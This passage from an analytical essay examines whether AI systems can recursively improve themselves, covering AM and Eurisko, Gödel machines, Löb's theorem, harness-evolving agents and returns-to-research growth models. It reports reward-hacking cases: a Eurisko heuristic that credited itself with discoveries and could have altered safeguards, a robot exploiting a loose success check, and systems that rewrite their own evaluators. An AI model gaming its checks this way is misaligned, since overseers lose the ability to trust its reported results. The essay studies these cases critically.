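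Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, address this more directly. Let *Q* be the probabilities that a model gives to different texts, and *R* those of a successor trained to predict the model's output. With unlimited samples, the successor's expected loss is

*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q* ‖ *R*),

where *H*(*Q*) is fixed, and *D*(*Q* ‖ *R*) measures how far *R* is from *Q*. The loss is lowest when *R* = *Q*. A perfect student of its own output therefore stays exactly as it was, and an imperfect one drifts in no particular direction. Zenil and colleagues conclude that improvement needs some criterion that the model's own output doesn't supply.

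Correcting a model's errors doesn't require much human data. Suppose a share α of each update comes from a fixed outside source, and the rest from the current model. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the original error still shrinks towards zero, even though almost all the later data is the model's own. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the error remains forever. The outcome depends on how much correction builds up over time. The rules of Go, a proof checker or an experiment can also provide correction, so it doesn't have to come as data.

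Zenil and colleagues' result rules out one simple form of bootstrapping, in which a model keeps imitating itself, and few developers rely on that. The paper's subtitle sounds much stronger, saying that self-improvement and the singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis". But the paper defines that term by what a system does, so a neural network that proposes explicit programs or theories and tests them would qualify. FunSearch arguably already qualifies.

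The assumption that the successor imitates all of the output matters. Suppose a developer has a model answer each question 101 times and trains the successor only on the most common answer. The successor gets no outside signal, but if the model was right 60% of the time and its errors were independent, the successor can learn to be right about 98% of the time on the first attempt. This is pooling again, with the model's own attempts as the advisers. A second round would change almost nothing, because the successor already gives the majority answer nearly every time. And on a question where the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the procedure trains the successor to be wrong nearly every time. So self-training without an outside signal can improve a model, but in this form the improvement is bounded.

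"Outside" also means outside the model's current opinions, not necessarily outside the computer. A system with a built-in proof checker could go on discovering theorems while sealed off from the world. Zenil and colleagues accept this. Their paper relies on the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem that implies computation can't add information about the world beyond what the data and background knowledge already contain. But computation can bring out consequences that were hidden in practice, such as the factors of a large number. A sealed system could therefore become much better at mathematics, though it couldn't learn whether a new drug works.

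A more serious difficulty for the bootstrapping argument is that the verifier may have to improve along with the model. The rules of Go stay the same however good the player becomes, but a machine that gets better at research in general also needs better ways to judge research. If it designs those itself, they may come to favor whatever it already tends to produce. Zenil and colleagues regard this as the hard case, and Chen and colleagues found very few systems that work in a fully closed loop, without people checking the results.

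AI research has good verifiers for some of its work. A researcher or a machine can measure whether a change makes a program faster or lowers a model's prediction loss, and a model that makes many attempts can surpass its teachers at tasks like these. Decisions about which problem to work on next are much harder to score, because the results may take months to arrive and nobody finds out what the alternatives would have produced. Chen and colleagues add that someone must first decide what is worth measuring, and a better verifier doesn't make that decision.

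## Programs that improve themselves

Premise (3) is that such a machine can design and improve intelligent machines. This doesn't follow from premises (1) and (2), because a system might prove theorems that no mathematician could and still be no help in building its successor.

People use "self-improvement" for three different activities. Suppose a delivery company has a program that plans routes for its vans. If the program shortens today's plan, it improves an *answer*, and the gain lasts only for the day. If somebody changes the program so that it plans shorter routes every day, they improve the *solver*. If the company finds a better way to look for such changes, perhaps by testing each one on a year of old orders instead of a single day's, it improves the *improver*, and later changes to the solver are likely to be better.

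The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished three similar levels in 2015, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. At the first level, a program changes its own code without necessarily getting better, like a computer virus that disguises itself. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement raises the program's ability to improve, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang judge that no deployed system has convincingly achieved it.

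The delivery company could keep shortening its routes for years with an improver that never changes. In AI research, though, the solver and the improver can be the same program. Improving software is mostly a programming task, so an AI system that gets better at programming may also get better at improving AI systems, including itself.

### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, who later started Cyc, built the best-known early programs of this kind. AM, which he finished in 1976, looked for interesting mathematics. It started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and some 250 hand-written rules of thumb, or *heuristics*. It kept a list of possible tasks, scored each by how promising it looked, and always did the one with the highest score. A task might be to find examples of a concept or to define a new concept by altering an old one, and AM used the results to add new tasks to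 the list.

AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp. Leaving out the step that ends the process, the test for whether two lists are equal looks like this:

`equal(x, y) = equal(first(x), first(y)) and equal(rest(x), rest(y))`

If you delete the first condition, the program no longer compares the items. It only steps through both lists and checks that they end together, so it tests whether they have the same length. AM deleted this condition and then replaced every item with the same symbol, which made all lists of three items identical. It had arrived at the natural numbers.

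AM then moved on to arithmetic. One of its heuristics was to examine extreme cases, so it examined numbers with very few divisors. Those with exactly two are the primes. It then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It had no way to prove either. It also examined numbers with unusually many divisors, which the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied in 1915.

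Lenat's program AM made fewer discoveries as it moved further from set theory. He first attributed this to its heuristics, which stayed the same while the subject changed. His next program, Eurisko, was a serious attempt to make a program improve its own heuristics. It represented heuristics as the same kind of object as concepts, so it could apply heuristics to heuristics, alter them, and score the new ones by their results.

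Eurisko's most famous success was in a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat had it fight simulated battles at night and weeded out its worse ideas in the mornings. Eurisko won a national tournament in 1981 with a fleet of mostly slow, heavily armoured ships, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%.

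One of the heuristics that Eurisko wrote soon had nearly the highest score possible. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, so they could also have changed any safeguard he put there. He ended up moving a small part of the program to where heuristics couldn't change it.

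In the early 1980s, Lenat and John Seely Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* explained why AM's discoveries dwindled. AM had depended on a close match between Lisp and mathematics. Many basic mathematical ideas are very short programs in Lisp, and a small edit to a short program often gives another meaningful idea, as it did with equality. As AM's concepts became more complicated, their definitions got longer, and nearly every edit produced nonsense. Heuristics were long to begin with, so editing them worked badly from the start. Lenat made the most important improvement himself. He got Eurisko working by inventing a language in which heuristics, too, were made of small parts that the program could usefully change.

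(Critics also questioned whether AM's code did everything that Lenat's thesis described.)

### Is unlimited self-improvement a fallacy?

Hall writes that people cite AM and Eurisko more often than any other programs in connection with the bootstrap fallacy, ironically because they came closest to the kind of learning everyone wanted. People called bootstrapping a fallacy because program after program had stalled at a disappointing level, and they concluded that every such program would.

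Hall asked whether there is some level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He called this level *universality*, by analogy with computers. A simple calculator can only do the sums its makers built into it, but a machine with a few more abilities can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Learning might have a similar threshold.

He gives three arguments against it:

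- **Animals.** Many animals learn, but every species has a clear ceiling. People also learn in fixed phases and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. No known mind has improved itself exponentially.
- **Experience.** AI researchers had been trying for fifty years. Automatic programming, the obvious way for a program to extend itself, was a strong field around 1980 and had largely disappeared by 2007.
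- **Inductive bias.** Every learner has to favour some patterns before it has seen enough data to settle the matter. Shown 2, 4, 8, most people guess 16, though infinitely many rules fit. A stronger bias makes learning faster but also narrower, and makes the learner more likely to get stuck on a solution that is merely better than those close to it.

On the other side, Hall points out that evolution works much like AM. It alters existing structures, and each new structure adds more possible alterations to search. By the reasoning that explains AM's failure, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, there must be some way to keep such a search manageable. Hall also thinks the enormous difference between what people and chimpanzees have achieved, despite their genetic closeness, is easiest to explain if our ancestors crossed a threshold. He found the argument from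 the scientific community, which keeps learning by trying many ways of thinking, the most convincing.

The argument from experience has held up least well. Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but language models became good at programming quite early. They also avoid the problem that stopped AM. Training on millions of programs transfers knowledge that bootstrapping had lacked, so a model doesn't make blind edits, and many of the changes it proposes make sense even in a long program.

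Chimpanzees show that a mind can be stuck below a threshold, but they can't show that no threshold exists. The argument from inductive bias is better, but it proves less than it seems to, because bootstrapping requires only a machine that can keep getting better at building AI, not one that can learn everything. Such a machine could still get stuck, however. In The Technium's *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, Kevin Kelly pictures kinds of mind as hills of different heights. A mind can reach the top of its own hill and be unable to cross to a higher one. It might even design something greater than itself, whose own successors then stall.

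Kelly suggests that a mind unable to design a greater mind might still create conditions in which one emerges. Neural networks arguably develop this way already, since researchers design the training process but not the resulting abilities.

Evolution, the gap between people and chimpanzees, and the record of science also prove less than Hall needs. Evolution shows that a search can continue for billions of years, but not that it can be quick. The gap between people and chimpanzees may well mean that our ancestors crossed a threshold, but a mind that has crossed one could still get stuck below the next. Science has greatly improved people's knowledge and instruments but has left scientists' brains much the same. It is therefore good evidence that a community of able minds can keep learning, but only indirect evidence about a community that redesigns its own members.

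### A machine that proves its improvements

In 2003 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design, the *Gödel machine*, that would change itself only after proving that the change was worth making. It starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment, plus a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what its makers know about the environment, and the *utility* it is supposed to maximise. The search looks for some new piece of code for which it can prove

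expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search.

When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the switch.

Before Schmidhuber's machine rewrites itself, it has to prove that switching now beats waiting for something better. Suppose it has 100 days left and earns 10 points a day. A rewrite that takes five days to install and then earns 12 points a day would bring in 95 × 12 = 1,140 points, more than the 1,000 it would earn by never changing. But if ten more days of searching would lead to a rewrite that earns 20 points a day and also takes five days to install, waiting would bring in 10 × 10 + 85 × 20 = 1,800. Because the machine has to rule out such cases, Schmidhuber could prove that any switch it makes is the best available choice, given its axioms.

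The proof searcher is part of the code, so the machine can rewrite it too. A single test therefore covers changes to the solver, the improver, and the code that improves the improver.

In practice, useful changes rarely come with proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to an AI programmer. The tool may help, or it may cause errors in a model unfamiliar with it, and nobody can prove in advance which will happen. Without a proof, a Gödel machine stays as it is. The design is safe, but we can learn very little from it about how far a real system would get.

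### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Even a machine that is good at finding proofs runs into trouble when it considers building a successor like itself. Suppose a machine, A, acts only if it can prove in some formal system *T* that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster machine, B, that follows the same rule. A can't check all of B's future actions now, because B is supposed to think of things that A can't. It needs a general argument:

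1. B will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore B's actions will be safe.

Step 2 looks harmless, but A has to prove it inside *T*. Write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that

if *T* proves (□*P* → *P*), then *T* proves *P*.

If *T* could prove step 2 for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

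To see why, let *P* be the statement 0 = 1, and suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since *T* also proves that 0 ≠ 1, it proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in *T*. This means *T* proves its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this problem for self-modifying machines in 2013. The simplest way around it is to give the successor a weaker system. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with the added axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ be *T*₁ with the same kind of axiom about *T*₁, and so on. A machine that uses *T*₁₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉, but the tenth successor uses *T*₀ and can't approve another in this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found constructions that avoid this descent, though these had other drawbacks.

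Another approach gives up certainty. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a *logical inductor*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It can learn to trust its own later estimates, roughly as a person expects to know more next year. It is far too slow to use, but it shows that a program can have a good deal of trust in its own reasoning based on something weaker than proof.

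None of this counts much against premise (3). Engineers approve new machines by testing them, without proving that their own reasoning is sound, and a machine could do the same. But testing gives no guarantee, and a small chance of a bad change at each step adds up over many successors. If each generation has a 1% chance of a bad change, a line of 100 successors has only about a 37% chance of avoiding one.

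### Whether a program has to understand itself

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that lasting self-improvement requires *introspection*, which they define as a program's ability to simulate its own operation. They start from von Neumann's idea of a threshold of complexity and from programs that print their own source code. Such a program contains a template of itself and instructions for filling it in, much as von Neumann's constructor carries its own description on a tape.

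Their construction joins three operations:

*f* = *M* ∘ *V* ∘ *f*ₜ

Given some code, *f*ₜ simulates it for a limited number of steps, *V* scores the result, and *M* produces modified code. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that some program behaves exactly as if *f* had been applied to its own code. When run, this program in effect simulates itself, scores the result and writes a modified version, which can then do the same.

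So a self-improver of this kind is possible, in the sense that such a program exists. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's *introspection threshold conjecture* is the stronger claim that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure. They add that meeting this condition doesn't guarantee better performance, and they prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement. They think current language models have only "quasi-introspection", because the models show some signs of monitoring themselves but lack complete access to their own workings.

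The conjecture is plausible for a program sealed off from everything else, but I doubt that bootstrapping requires an AI system to understand its own weights. Human engineers routinely improve neural networks whose weights they can't interpret, by changing the training and looking at the results. An AI system could design a successor in the same way. It would need the training code, the data and the test results, which are ordinary files.

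### Rewriting the harness

Most recent self-improving programs start with a language model and change its *harness* rather than its weights. The harness is everything around the model that lets it act, such as its instructions, its tools and the code that determines when it stops. A model with a harness is an *agent*. Because the harness is ordinary text and code, an agent that can program can edit its own harness.

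Chen, Wang and Qu divide the field in two. *Bounded self-refinement* improves a system against a fixed external test. *Open-ended self-improvement* also changes the test or the improvement mechanism, leaving no fixed reference point. Nearly all the papers in their survey are about the bounded kind.

STOP, an early example from 2023, uses a very short program, called the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the one with the highest score. Eric Zelikman and colleagues ran the improver on its own code, keeping the model and the scoring fixed. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that the improved improver did better than the original on the same tasks when the model was GPT-4, but not when it was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. We'd expect this result if self-improvement has a threshold, although three models are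 not many to judge by.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's aim and replaces his proofs with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues began with one simple agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing whole files. Each of 80 rounds went like this:

1. The system chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
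2. The parent went through the logs of its own test results and proposed one new feature.
3. It added the feature to its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted a set of programming tasks, and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and in a separate run from 14.2% to 30.7% on another set called Polyglot. The agents had learned to view part of a file, replace a particular piece of text, and make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. Any programmer might have thought of these tools. They also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

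The archive was important because progress wasn't steady. It let the search go down one hill and up another, in Kelly's terms. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a system that always built on its latest version did less well.

The agents could change only their own harness. Claude's weights, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents stayed the same, so the improvement was bounded. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried having the original agent make all the changes. The early gains from that version tapered off quickly, while the self-modifying version kept improving. The run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the researchers leave open whether a longer one would have gone further.

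Some self-improving systems rely on the assumption that an agent that solves more programming tasks is also better at improving agents. This is plausible, since both are programming, but it isn't always true. Work on a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the system's search is therefore guided by a measure of the whole family of descendants.

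### Improving algorithms and training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for better algorithms. People supply a starting program and an automatic way to score it, and language models propose edits, as in FunSearch. The models and the scoring method stay fixed during a run.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method had needed 49 since 1969. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve also sped up one operation used in training the Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a case of a system helping to produce its successor. But a 1% saving shortens a 100-day run by only one day. This makes the next model slightly cheaper to train but does not directly make it more intelligent.

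*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a research team does. AI agents took over the later training of Nemotron, an open NVIDIA model with 30 billion weights, for a public competition in solving logic puzzles. In each round, eight agents started from the same human-checked training setup. One left it unchanged for comparison, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change to the data or the training method. Another agent then read all the results and planned the next round.

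| Round | Internal test | Competition leaderboard |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The top human entry scored 0.87, and the agents placed 8th out of about 4,000. The later rounds gained half as much as the earlier ones, though there was little room left to improve if 0.87 was close to the best achievable score.

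By round 3, the agents had found ways to raise the internal score a great deal, mostly on one type of puzzle, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The planning agent concluded that the internal test had become misleading. For round 4, it asked for changes that might lower the internal score but still help on the leaderboard, and this worked. Shi and colleagues see this as a discovery and not just optimisation, because the system changed what it counted as evidence.

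That seems fair up to a point, but the campaign happened only once, and people had written the rule that the leaderboard outranks the internal test. The agents couldn't change that rule or the starting setup that ensured their experiments would run. An earlier version, in which specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work as a human team would, had failed.

The trained Nemotron never became one of the agents, so the system improved an AI model without improving itself. This supports premise (3) because it shows that AI can do some of the work of making AI better, but it doesn't show a self-improvement loop. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* quotes Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, who doubts that such experiments lead to recursive self-improvement. He points out that computer programs have refined themselves in response to feedback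 for decades, and that doing the research needed for a more powerful successor is much harder.

### Did the improver get better?

A rising score can mislead in several ways. Suppose a system tries 99 changes, none of which makes any difference, and keeps a change whenever it beats the best score so far. Scores vary by luck. The *n*th score has a 1/*n* chance of being the highest yet, so the system will keep about

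1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

useless changes. If luck typically moves a score by 3 points, the best of the 100 scores will be about 7.5 points above the starting one on average. Chen, Zhu and Zheng use this calculation to show why a system needs a final test that played no part in choosing the changes. (Luck can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain of 30 points. On 200 tasks, it moves a score by only about 3.5 points.)

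Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that the improver got better, because the program it works on has changed too. Suppose two programs both score zero, but any improver would add 10 points to the first and 80 to the second. If an old improver works on the first program and a new one works on the second, the new one will look eight times as good even though the two improvers are equally good.

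The remedy is a *swap test*, in which the old and new improvers each get a copy of the same starting program and the same budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver differs slightly because the two runs soon have different agents to work on. It shows that letting the improver change helped over a whole run, but not that a later agent would have done better than an earlier one from the same starting program.

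Chen, Zhu and Zheng looked for such tests in 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 made some relevant comparison, but only 4 ran a swap test with equal budgets. In one of the four, MetaRSI, the updated improver clearly did better, adding 7.2 points to the same system to which the original added 4.9. Another, STOP, had mixed results. An AI assistant did much of the audit's coding and made more mistakes than the human coder, but a person independently checked the improver comparisons.

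*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a direct swap test of AIDE², a system in which an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner agent that does machine learning research. After 50 steps, the researchers moved the improved inner agent to the outer position and compared it with the original human-designed agent, starting both from the same place. They call this the *ignition test*, because gains can compound only if the new agent is better at improving agents. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps. The two groups finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. With only three runs each, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

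There is some evidence that machines can improve programs that improve other programs, but it is much weaker than the evidence that they can improve programs that solve problems.

### Later rounds

In several systems, the gains shrink quickly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite one called ECG-RSI, which gained 13.07 points on outside benchmarks in its first round, 3.01 in its second and 0.38 in its third. Its scores on three of the seven benchmarks fell in the last round. Another system did best after two rounds, and one more round lowered its score on financial tasks from 66.1 to 58.3. In a benchmark for studying self-improvement searches, 78% of the searches that continued past their best result ended on a worse one.

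*Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) followed two small models through ten rounds of training on their own experience. Their scores on a set of science tasks fluctuated around the starting level at first and rose noticeably only in the later rounds, while their scores on a set of search questions barely changed. The paper attributes the difference to how much the models still had to learn on each task.

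Shrinking gains are therefore hard to interpret. The improver may be producing fewer useful ideas, as AM did. But any fixed benchmark has a maximum score, so a system that already scores 95% can't gain another 13 points, however good its improver is. A system that also found harder problems to work on might keep improving for longer, if it could still check its answers.

### Changing the test

Letting a system change its own test is the step into open-ended improvement, and it brings back the problem of Eurisko's cheating heuristic. In a robotics experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, each change had to pass several checks before the system kept it. The robot was supposed to reach a target, but the check counted it as having arrived once it touched an imaginary sphere around the target. The robot learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface, and after 123 rounds it had never completed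 the full task. It found this gap without changing the test, and a system that writes its own tests could widen such a gap.

In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and 8 of those 14 reported no fixed outside standard for such changes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets its grading agents evolve alongside the agents that do the work, but it checks each new grader against a fixed standard, a set of labels that don't change. Even so, its evolved proof-writer beat a human-designed one only when the system's own grader was on the judging panel. Without that grader, the two scored about the same (4.03 and 4.08).

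Schemes that rank self-improving systems put changes to the improvement process at or near the top. Duan and colleagues proposed five levels in September 2026, from systems that carry out improvements to systems that improve the process of improvement. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which describes a loop for improving robots' skills, claims only the first three levels for its own work. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) has a fairly strict requirement for the top of its own scale. A system must alter something like its objective, its training rule or its way of choosing between candidates, and keep the change for later rounds. A robot that writes new training code for each task doesn't qualify, because it is still running the same improvement mechanism.

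These levels are useful for checking what a paper claims, but a machine needn't reach them in order. AlphaEvolve would rank low because it works on whatever program people give it, yet its results were used in training a leading model. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that Duan and colleagues describe a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans. A laboratory could give its AI systems more and more of the work while people kept control of the final test, and each new system could still do the work better than the one before.

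## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

Suppose AI systems do all the research at an AI company, and they find a way to run themselves on half as many chips. The company can now run twice as many automated researchers on the chips it has, which should speed up the search for the next improvement. But the researchers have also used up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement should be harder to find. Premise (4), that the gains continue and each successor improves the next by enough, depends on which effect is stronger.

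### The growth equation

Much of the recent work on this question starts from the equation

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the capability of the AI systems on some scale, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant. The *returns exponent*, p, determines how strongly present capability feeds its own growth. Doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^p, but the next doubling has twice as far to go, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last one. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

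| p | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30.3 years | no limit |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |

At p = 1.2, the curve has a vertical asymptote, so A passes every finite level before a fixed date. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to do this. He points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the equation would stop fitting at some stage, but that it might first describe an enormous rise in capability quite well.

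A value of p = 0.7 does only limited damage to the bootstrapping argument. Progress keeps slowing in percentage terms, but ten doublings still make A about a thousand times as large within 30 years. With any fixed p, A eventually passes every level. For gains to keep halving and never add up to much, as in Chalmers's series, there would have to be something worse, such as a ceiling or an exponent that keeps falling. So p > 1 is the test for self-sustaining acceleration, but machines could far surpass people without it, though other obstacles would have much longer to interfere.

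### Where the exponent comes from

Ord derives p from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of a technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 0.7, ten times as many researchers make progress only about five times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At β = 0.5, once the technology is four times as efficient, the same researchers improve it at half the former percentage rate.

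With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth slow down. But if AI does all the research, the number of researchers depends on A. Let C be the compute available for running them. If A is the efficiency with which AI systems use compute, then L = C × A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

So if compute stays the same, p = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. For example, with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, p is 1.2, and progress accelerates.

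Many papers state the same condition as λ/β > 1 and call this ratio r, or the *returns to research effort*. It is easy to confuse with p because both have a threshold of 1 (Ord writes r for what is p here), but their values usually differ. The ratio determines whether progress would accelerate, but not how quickly. For example, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, which gives a ratio of 1.25 but a p of only 1.08. With λ = 1.25 and β = 1, both are 1.25. If the first doubling takes a year, the asymptote comes after about 18.5 years with the *GATE* values and 6.3 years with the others.

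The exponent also doesn't determine how fast the process starts. If full automation multiplied the research workforce by 1,000, and λ were 0.7, progress would immediately become about 126 times as fast, whatever the value of β. Someone confident that p is below 1 can therefore still expect a burst of very rapid progress. Ord makes a similar point about danger, which is that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, every year would bring a decade's worth of change.

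The derivation assumes full automation. While people still do part of the work, doubling the AI labour doesn't double the research effort. It also assumes that progress adds more researchers of the same quality, which is why Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He thinks the result may be a lower bound, since the systems could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent.

### Estimates for software

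Nobody can measure λ and β in a fully automated laboratory yet, but past research gives some idea of their ratio. If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, λ/β is roughly the number of times efficiency has doubled for each doubling of effort. After full automation, doubling efficiency would also double research effort, which would produce another 1.5 doublings of efficiency if the ratio is 1.5, but only half a doubling if it is 0.5.

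Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate this ratio for AI companies. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so that a given capability needs a third as much training compute as the year before, and that research effort triples too. The ratio is then exactly 1, which is the threshold. Both inputs are rough. The estimates they list for efficiency growth range from 1.5 times a year (for pretraining small models) to ten times a year (for everything that goes into a model). If effort triples, these give ratios of about 0.4 and 2.1.

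Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied this in more detail in 2024. According to *GATE*, they found ratios of around 1.25 in several areas of software, including computer vision and chess programs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes from their work that returns may well be high enough for p to exceed 1, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reach a somewhat more confident conclusion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They find that software efficiency has probably grown faster than the research effort needed to improve it, so full automation would probably lead to further acceleration. Their finding is not really independent evidence, though. Davidson and Houlden say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that both their own paper and Eth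 and Davidson's rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for three subfields of AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the central values were between 1.2 and 1.9, with these 90% intervals:

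- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

Only the last excludes values below 1. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports that Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI alone was about 0.95. Ho and Whitfill consider the data less reliable than most people realise and want experiments instead.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p = 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. If the central estimates are right, after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

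The value of 1.40 for λ is odd, however. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped one another instead of duplicating work. More likely, AI companies were adding computers at the same time, and the estimates attributed the resulting progress to the researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make the ratio look too high.

How much this matters depends on whether it affects only λ or the ratio as well. If we keep the average ratio of 1.39 but set λ to 1, β becomes 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, which is still very fast. But if the true ratio is 28% lower than the estimate, it is 1, and there is no acceleration.

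Other errors could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the names on published papers, so their result depends on which papers belong to a field. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which could make returns look too low. They also measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of automated researchers depends more directly on how efficiently companies run them. Economists have tested these equations mostly on technologies that improve by a few percent a year.

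Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure the whole loop as it works today, without assuming full automation. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive, and they roughly estimate that each point has so far made it 9% more productive.

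### An exponent that falls

Even if p is above 1, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and they show how this unevenness can produce a temporary "growth spurt".

Suppose training a model costs $100 million, split equally between a process that AI systems are good at improving and one that they can't improve. If they repeatedly halve the cost of the first process, the total falls from $100 million to $75 million, $62.5 million and $56.25 million. The early savings are large, but the total can never fall below $50 million, so training can become at most twice as efficient unless the systems also learn to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with the basic design of a neural network, where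 a proper test can be expensive.

Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. A program that uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can't become more than twice as fast on the same chip.

Hendrik Luuk, who works on machine learning at Pfizer, argues that there is a similar limit on how much intelligence contributes to research. His paper *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models a researcher who chooses which hypothesis to test next. In one case, almost all the available hypotheses are useless, and an ordinary researcher picks a good one 10% of the time. A perfect researcher picks a good one every time and so makes progress ten times as fast, which is the most anyone can achieve. In Luuk's simulations, picking good hypotheses 100% of the time instead of 90% made the search only 2% to 12% faster.

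This follows from how he sets up the problem. The better researcher chooses from the same list of hypotheses and takes just as long over each test. A real one might think of a hypothesis that isn't on the list, or find one test that rules out fifty at once. IEET makes roughly this reply to the claim that slow experiments limit progress. How long an experiment takes can depend on the designer's intelligence, in ways that are hard to predict.

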